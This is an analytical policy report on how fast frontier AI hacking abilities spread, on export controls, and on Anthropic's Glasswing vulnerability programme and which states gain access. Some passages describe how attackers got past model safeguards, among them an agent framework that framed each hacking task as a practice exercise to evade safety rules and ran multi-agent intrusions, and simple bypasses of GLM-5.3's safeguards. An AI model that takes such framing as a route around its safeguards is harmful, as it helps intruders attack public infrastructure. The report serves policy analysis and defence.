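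Critics and defenders come nearest to agreement on delay. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country time before competitors catch up, and think the main question is how to use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly calls the interval before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and urges governments to make the most of it. A limit that only delays can still help a non-frontier state if the state has enough time and the tools to repair its systems. The NPT required no such effort, since a state whose neighbours had no bomb was already safe from their bombs.

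## How fast frontier capabilities spread to other developers and attackers

The value of Toner's buffer depends on how long it lasts. The capability lag is the time between when a frontier model first shows an ability and when a widely available model does. Most recent measurements fall between two and ten months. A limit lengthens the lag only if it slows the route by which an ability is spreading.

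### Routes out of the first developer

A rival with enough chips, data and engineers can develop the same ability independently, and it knows from the leader's announcement that the goal is reachable. A limit on entry slows this catch-up, because a company short of chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. A cap on development could prevent it, but only by stopping the leaders from reaching the ability.

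Published methods make catching up cheaper. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's newest model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a model to carry out tasks after it has learned from a large body of text. A competitor who reads this learns where the improvement came from without paying for the experiments. None of the four kinds of limit covers research papers or company blogs. Less knowledge spreads this way only when developers choose to keep their methods secret, and even then engineers who change employers take much of what they know with them.

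Distillation copies a model's results instead of its methods. A company asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Forkast, a news site, the White House official Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot covertly distilled Fable, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, on a large scale. Limiting access is the natural defence, since identity checks and account bans make the answers harder to collect. Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder, a technology news site, has suggested this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 was weak at cyberattacks. That would make sense if the stronger model refused questions about hacking, leaving few good answers to learn from.

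A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model at once. Customer checks can't prevent this, so protection depends on the developer's security, and even Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a company can keep out the best state spies. Theft is perhaps the most worrying route for a small state with a hostile, well-funded neighbour, because the lag shrinks to almost nothing and the thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

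When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets its abilities on the same day. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the developer can then no longer monitor users or ban them. A limit on releasing weights would address this directly, but it would have to bind the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models. The United States has no such limit on its own companies either. Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

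Falling costs eventually spread abilities that other measures have held back. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. AISI's figures show a steep fall in price over a much shorter period. DeepSeek's open V4-Pro did about as well on separate hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A limit on entry can do little about this, because it works by controlling large purchases of chips.

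### How long the lag is

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. That comparison appears to stop at the end of 2025. Since January 2026, Epoch AI estimates, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The two averages cover different periods and groups of models, so they are not evidence that the lag has fallen from seven months to four.

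For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on another combined index and the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The lag drops when a strong open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so figures from release day show the lag at its lowest.

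The measured gap also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. An attacker's target is not on any public benchmark, so a government should probably give the private results more weight.

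Hacking ability seems to spread faster than general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as good overall as an American model from December 2025 but matched one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. AISI tested the same model and found it four months behind on 70 separate hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on attacking simulated networks from start to finish. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, though a whole attack is closer to what a criminal would attempt.

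A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can finish. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any moment closed models can finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

All these counts start when a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lag could be longer. A government can't use those extra months if it doesn't know the private model exists.

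### Exploit building, April to October 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from beginning to end on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software, for example to take control of someone else's computer. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

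Open models approached this ability gradually. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, and Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

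Kimi K3 did better on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models managed six and seven. Whether one success in ten counts as having the ability depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. At that rate, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and an attacker might not get ten attempts on a real one.

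The nearest open-weight match for Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The lag for this ability was therefore four to five months, including two weeks from Z.ai's voluntary limit on release.

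Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from alarm about open ones, but its finding has independent support. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 attacked recent versions of Firefox with $1,000 of computing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a longer lag for the same model. Part of the difference may come from counting from different dates. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* the six to seven months as counted back from the present, which gives late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

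Moonshot tried to hold the ability back in another way. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test on real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved (per cent) |
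|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

Removing data reduced the new Moonshot model's gain over its predecessor by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained. The reduction was probably small because exploiting software depends largely on programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. An attacker could also recover about half of the lost points by downloading DeepSeek's model instead. Removing data is worth doing if it does little harm to ordinary users, but here it barely delayed the spread of hacking skill.

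### Why leaders usually meet a danger first

Leading developers usually keep their advantage as costs fall, and Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time because computing power gets cheaper and training methods need less of it. Pilz and colleagues call this increasing compute efficiency and separate two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the largest budget, gets more for the same money.

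Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model with some ability takes 1,000 units of computing power today. The leader has 1,000 units and a follower has 100. Efficiency triples each year, and neither buys more chips. After a year, the follower's 100 units can do the work that 300 do today. After about 25 months they can do the work of 1,000, so the follower can gain the ability. By then the leader's chips can do the work of 10,000, and the leader already has any new abilities that take between 1,000 and 10,000 of today's units. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, similarly describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

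This is fairly good news for a non-frontier state, because the first sign of a dangerous ability will usually come from one of a few large companies, which can test for it and warn others. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those companies to evaluate their models for new risks and share what they find. But Toner raises the possibility that someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no lag.

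### Delay or lasting denial

Toner argues against long-term non-proliferation because of the same fall in cost. She thinks governments can hope to track the frontier, meaning the largest and most expensive systems at any time, because those systems need so many chips. But any fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, becomes cheaper every year, however expensive it is at first. Misuse by terrorists and criminals depends on fixed abilities of this kind. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

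She concludes that governments should use the lag to strengthen their defences and should not expect to keep the ability from attackers permanently. She does see value in modest delay, with developers keeping their most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also favour adaptation, partly for a different reason. They argue that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Heim also co-wrote that paper, so he evidently did not conclude from the leaders' advantage he describes that controls would be enough.

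The best reply from the non-proliferation side is that the speed of diffusion is not fixed, and that delays compound if chips, weights and methods are all secure. The example of the leader and the follower can be extended to test this. The follower catches up after

t = ln(C / c) / ln(r × g) years

C is the computing power that the leader first needed for the ability, and c is what the follower has at that moment. Each year the requirement falls by a factor of r, and the follower's computing power grows by a factor of g. With C/c at 10, and with invented values for r and g, the results are:

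| Situation | r | g | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3 | 2 | 15.4 |
| Leaders keep methods secret | 2 | 2 | 19.9 |
| Chip controls stop the follower's growth | 3 | 1 | 25.2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 39.9 |

Secrecy alone adds between four and five months and chip controls alone add nearly ten, but together they add more than 24, so each measure hurts the follower more when the other is in place. The reply is right in this respect, and judging each control separately would undervalue them.

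If somebody steals or publishes a model's weights after six months, followers gain its capabilities then, however much longer other restrictions would have delayed them. The lag therefore depends on the fastest route, which at present is usually a Chinese company's open release. American secrecy and chip controls may slow that company, but they don't stop it from publishing what it has. A delay of some months is plausible under these conditions, but indefinite denial would require every other capable developer either to cooperate in withholding the capability or to fail to develop it.

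The two sides may disagree less than their public arguments suggest. Toner finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own position. In her reading, Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception because they want to keep such models from terrorists indefinitely.

### Comparing the lag with the time to prepare

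If limits only buy time, a non-frontier state needs to know whether it can do enough with that time. Let L be the lag in months. Let T be the number of months the state needs, from the ability's first appearance, to repair its systems and train its people. Attackers have the ability and the state is not ready for

E = T − L months

or for no time at all if L is at least as large as T. With L = 7 and T = 12, the state is exposed for five months. Seven months is within the measured range. Twelve is invented, and a country with old hospital and water systems might need much longer.

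A limit that adds more than five months lifts L above T and removes the exposure. The state can also use the time to shorten T, for instance by having a frontier model search its software for flaws. These are the main possibilities:

| Case | L | T | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Limit adds three months | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Limit adds six months | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Limit adds three months, and the state gets better tools | 10 | 9 | 0 |
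| Limit adds three months, but also keeps tools from the state | 10 | 16 | 6 |

In the last case the limit works as intended against attackers but leaves the state worse off than no limit would. The second case is harder to judge. If attacks come at a steady rate, cutting exposure from five months to two reduces the expected harm by 60 per cent. If attackers are waiting to strike and the first attack does most of the damage, two months of exposure may be nearly as bad as five, and the limit helps only if L reaches T.

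T also assumes that the state starts work on the first day. If a government waits for an attack before acting, a longer lag delays the attack but leaves the government no better prepared. A government with good warning can start before the ability exists, so Toner counts better forecasting as a second way to lengthen the buffer. Five months of reliable warning would help this state as much as a limit that added five months to the lag, without requiring any foreign developer to hold back.

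L also varies by opponent. It describes attackers who wait for an open model. L is close to zero for a neighbour that can rent the closed model, except for uses that the developer's safeguards prevent.

Dangerous new abilities also keep appearing. If one appears every five months and each leaves the state exposed for five months, the state is never fully protected. A limit that adds three months to the lag L would reduce the exposure to two months in every five. But AISI's measurements suggest that L has been falling for hacking. If L fell to four months, the same limit would only bring it back to seven, and each new ability would again leave the state exposed for five months.

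## Cyberattacks and who receives the means of defence

Foreign companies and volunteers write most of the software a state runs, so how long it stays exposed to a new hacking ability depends partly on them. If they fix their software before attackers gain the ability, every user benefits, including governments that have never had access to a frontier model. AI developers have tried to bring this about through differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else.

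The best-documented attempt is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview and its successors with chosen organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic named 12 launch partners: itself; the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model.

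### From discovery to installation

A model first reads a program's code and flags a possible flaw. Someone then has to reproduce the flaw, because models raise false alarms. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers who look after the software. The maintainer releases a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, and operators have to install it on every affected computer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders by convention keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

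A country can benefit from this without taking part. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Browsers normally update themselves, so an official in Zambia gets the same repairs as one in California. Anthropic also reported serious flaws in every major operating system, and governments everywhere use those systems.

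Some of the software matters most to poorer countries. DHIS2 is a free system for collecting and analysing data, used mainly in public health. Its 2026 conference in Oslo drew people from 63 countries, including staff from 27 health ministries and government bodies, according to DHIS2 (2026). Anthropic's models found a flaw in DHIS2 that let a logged-in user extract anything in the database, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55084*, an entry in the American government's catalogue of software flaws. Patches for a related flaw came out on 9 June and the public description on 21 July, according to *CVE-2026-55081* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A health ministry without access to Mythos therefore had six weeks to update before anyone published the details. DHIS2 told operators that the links to its security notices would not work until later.

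Those six weeks are less safe than they sound, because attackers receive a patch on the same day as everyone else. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and Ament and colleagues' experiments on Firefox suggest that an open model can now do this cheaply. Once a flaw has been described publicly, attackers may need only hours to exploit it. In November 2026, they began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, within nine hours of its disclosure (Markovic, 2026, *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*). Operators typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to research by the credit-rating agency Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

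Old equipment takes even longer to fix. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. This could let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer that uses the library has to build the repaired version into an update, and each owner has to install it. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a device, its owner may have to replace it.

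Nobody abroad has a reason to examine software that only one country uses. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible, because it protects the most people with a scarce model. But the tax or land-registry system of a country of five million people will rarely qualify, however badly the country would suffer from losing it.

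A simple calculation, with invented numbers, indicates which operators gain from a wave of new patches. Suppose that a ministry uses software with an undiscovered flaw. Until someone publishes a patch, attackers must find the flaw themselves, and the chance that they use it against the ministry is a = 0.5 per cent a month. After the patch comes out, the flaw is easier to find, and the chance is b = 2 per cent a month until the ministry installs the patch, m months later. Adding up these small chances over a year gives:

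Risk without a patch = 12 × a = 6 per cent

Risk with a patch = m × b = 2m per cent

A ministry that installs the patch after one month cuts its risk from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. If it takes three months it gains nothing, and if it takes six its risk doubles to 12 per cent. A programme that finds and fixes flaws can therefore harm the operators that are slowest to install patches, at least for a while.

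The break-even delay is 12a/b, so it depends on how easily attackers can find flaws without a patch to guide them. As open models improve, a rises. If it reaches 1 per cent a month, a ministry can take up to six months to install the patch without being worse off. Counting the risk over two years instead of one also doubles the break-even delay, because an unpatched flaw does not go away. The danger to slow operators is mostly limited to the first year or two.

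### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
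| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. Most of the reports (3,225) went straight to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Anthropic adds that releasing a patch doesn't guarantee that many operators have installed it.

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count of fixed flaws, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers but not fixed. The two numbers add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total for reported flaws, so the dispute is only about how many of them count as fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, explains the gap. Anthropic's 629 includes every released fix it knows of, even if the maintainer never replied,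 while VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The larger figure is probably the better guide to how many fixes users can install.

Repair has fallen far behind discovery. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The number marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck treats the rise in duplicates as a further failure, because the longer a flaw is left, the more likely someone else is to find it first. The duplicates may be good news for users, since another finder's patch works just as well, but they are also a sign that attackers could find the same flaws.

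There are too few people to handle the reports. As early as May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Time that volunteers spend on false alarms delays real repairs for every country that uses the software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic attaches a suggested patch where it has one and tries to agree on a pace that each project can sustain. This should help, though maintainers still have to check the patches.

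Open-source maintainers also had only four to five months to prepare before the open model GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview in August. On 8 September, Anthropic's ledger still listed only 202 flaws as fixed.

None of these counts includes what the partners repaired in their own products, which may be the larger part of the benefit. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, accounted for 400 of the more than 10,000 serious flaws the programme had found by May, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Outsiders can check very little of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The company has a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws.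 It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in its ledger. Anyone can use the fingerprint later to check that the details Anthropic releases match what it recorded, but not to judge whether the flaw was important.

The most awkward figure for Anthropic on how much these flaws matter comes from VulnCheck. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Early repair may have kept the number low, or attackers may never have bothered with most of the flaws anyway, and nobody can yet tell which. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities.

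### Which governments received access

At first, access went mostly to American companies. Politico surveyed eight European cyber agencies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AISI, by contrast, received the preview in April.

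The May news report *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* says that the European Commission asked for access to the model for weeks without success. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI was still deciding who would receive its model, but a government refused by one of the two suppliers can ask the other.

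Singapore's digital ministry told parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos, knew of no local bank that had any, and could not test the model itself (MDDI, 2026). The government relied on published evaluations and on partners with access. The ministry was not especially alarmed. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was more widely available, had comparable hacking skills, and it expected open models to catch up within months, as GLM-5.3 largely did in August. On the same day, Singapore's cyber agency wrote to the boards of all critical infrastructure operators, telling them to review their defences. The government was also building its own tools to avoid depending on one outside party.

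In spring 2026 the US administration objected to giving more organisations access to Mythos because it said Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic still admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The company declined to name the new members. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the other six are Australia, New Zealand, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

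The list has no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. All 14 countries listed are friendly to the United States, and Anthropic had said in May that it would work with "US and allied governments" on the expansion. Being listed means only that some organisation based in the country has access. That organisation may be a power company or a hospital group rather than the government.

India was the least expected member. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* notes that it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its admission proved only partial. Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that after the American export-control order of June 2026 restricted the newer Mythos 5, India's IT ministry began testing critical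 code with other frontier models instead of waiting.

Even close allies and American agencies had uneven access. CISA, the agency that defends American civilian networks, got full use of Mythos Preview only around 10 June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this may have been a single decision and not a policy. In either case, a government planning its defences has no promise of access.

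### Attacks on governments in late 2026

Cyberattacks can do serious damage to a small state, as they did in Costa Rica in 2022. In April the criminal group Conti broke into the finance ministry, and the government shut down its tax and customs systems. In May the new president declared a national emergency, and at the end of the month a second attack forced the public health service to take its computers offline. The attackers used ordinary criminal methods, years before AI agents could break into a network.

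By autumn 2026 AI agents were doing part of this work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", free programs that direct AI models through the steps of an intrusion. Security testers had built these programs for legitimate use, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with closed models bought from illegal resellers.

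Several non-frontier governments have described attacks of this kind. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions aided by an AI agent, which affected critical infrastructure operators. Canada's government found agent activity aimed at its systems and warned that it might take some public websites offline while it installed patches. Attackers reportedly used the Artex framework to breach the European Commission. American agencies also suffered intrusions, so being home to the frontier developers did not make the United States immune.

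Italy's cyber agency gave the fullest account. The attackers used a framework with built-in instructions to treat each hacking task as a practice exercise, which got around the model's safety rules. One agent assigned and reviewed the work of five others, which gathered information, mapped the targets, looked for flaws, broke in and kept the access open. They moved from one captured machine to systems with no direct internet connection, and compromised large numbers of systems within hours. The agency concluded that people with little experience could now carry out attacks that used to require skill and money.

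The scale of AI-enabled attacks is harder to establish than their method. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but a single flaw in popular software can also produce hundreds of reports. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

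These cases come from rich countries. Poorer states may have avoided such attacks so far, but it seems more likely that they lack an agency able to recognise an AI agent in a network log and report it publicly.

The November attacks are weak evidence that governments needed a model like Mythos to defend themselves. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and cost. The agencies recommended familiar defences: prompt patching, fewer systems open to the internet, and several layers of protection. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes the weaknesses that AI can now uncover in Britain to years of "tech on the cheap". Poorer states will often have more of these weaknesses.

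The attacks could also become more common even if the models don't improve. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums were still looking for tutors and for models without safeguards. He was watching for services that run the frameworks for a fee, which would let people who can't set up the frameworks themselves carry out these attacks.

In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its most difficult simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The test conditions favoured the models, which had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got some extra access from a setup error. But nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns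 that such progress changes the risk for all organisations. If open models gain the same ability, a network with every known patch installed may no longer be safe, and finding unknown flaws first will matter much more than it did in November.

### Differential access for the states left out

The case for differential access is that defenders need more time than attackers. If a developer releases a strong hacking model to everyone at once, criminals can use it on the first day, but a maintainer needs weeks to write a patch and operators need longer to install it. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Giving the model first to the maintainers of shared software lets them start repairs before most attackers have it, and a few maintainers can protect billions of people. A non-frontier state therefore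 has good reason to prefer differential access to an immediate general release, even if its own agencies don't get early access.

The objection is that a limit on access takes the means of defence only from those who obey it. Attackers can download open models, steal access or buy it from a reseller, while a law-abiding ministry that Anthropic has turned down goes without.

That argument holds for stolen and resold access, and the NCSC's mention of illegal resellers suggests this is a practical problem. It is much less convincing for open models, because defenders can download those too. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a ministry in Nairobi could get it as easily as a criminal could. From then on, the ministry was at a disadvantage for reasons other than Anthropic's list.

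Part of that disadvantage comes from the work itself. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) observes that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. An attacker can let an agent try things and fail nine times out of ten. If a defender's agent crashes a hospital's records system while testing it, the defender has caused the harm it was trying to prevent. So the hospital needs staff who can check the agent's findings, test a patch and undo it if it fails, and a place in Glasswing would not supply those staff.

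Public models can already help governments fix many flaws in software they own. Anthropic sells a scanning tool that runs on its generally available models, and in the tool's first three weeks customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the 629 open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since a company that fixes its own code doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. A finance ministry that holds the code of its tax system and employs programmers could do the same. A ministry that bought its system from a contractor that has since closed might have neither the code nor anyone who understands it.

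Anthropic accepts that its list is far too short. The list had about 200 members in June, and the company expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Its entry rules also make access harder for weak states. Every new member must meet the company's security requirements, because a thief could reach the model through a careless member. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the organisations with the weakest defences the hardest to admit.

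Selective access also adds to H, the harm a state can expect from the holders, because a model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for espionage. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the US National Security Agency, which both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, were using Mythos 5 before they lost access in June. An ally of the United States may not mind much, but a government that Washington regards as a target has to assume that such early access will be used against it.

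The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that most non-frontier states are better off with differential access than with immediate release to everyone. The gain is smaller than the early announcements implied, because maintainers fixed few of the open-source flaws in time. It comes mainly from repairs to operating systems, browsers and other shared products, and only those who install the repairs benefit.

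Well-run states outside the programme probably lose little. Singapore could patch quickly, use GPT-5.5 and learn from partners who had Mythos, and its ministers did not treat exclusion as an emergency. Large countries with a lot of their own software, such as India or Brazil, have more to lose because foreign maintainers will not examine their payment or identity systems. The objection is strongest for countries like these, which also have the engineers to use a frontier model.

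A poor state with old equipment and few technicians is in the worst position, and access to Mythos would do little to change that. It is like the ministry in the calculation above, which takes six months to install a patch and ends up with twice the risk. It would gain more from having more technicians to install updates and from replacing devices that no longer receive them.

These judgements depend on attackers continuing to rely on old weaknesses. If an open model gains the abilities that AISI measured in December, attackers will use it to find unknown flaws in local software that no foreign company has examined. A state that could not search that software earlier with a comparable model will start searching on the same day as the attackers.

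## Autonomous weapons and pressure from neighbours

Armed attacks, unlike cyberattacks, usually come from nearby, and Aiken defended an unequal nuclear rule partly because he feared armed neighbours. Most AI-guided weapons in use today don't need frontier AI. Limits on frontier developers would protect small states in the way Aiken's rule did only if hostile neighbours needed frontier AI to build autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action.

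### Small models on cheap chips

A drone that recognises its target and a headquarters that chooses targets use different kinds of AI. The drone's model must fit on a small onboard computer. If jamming cuts the radio link to the operator or blocks satellite navigation, the model can pick out a vehicle or building in the camera image and steer the last part of the flight. The headquarters uses larger models in a data centre to search intelligence, find patterns and compare plans. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that developers often train vision systems on specialised data for specific tasks, while large language models are trained on much broader material. A drone maker therefore needs good images of its targets far more than it needs a frontier developer's data centre.

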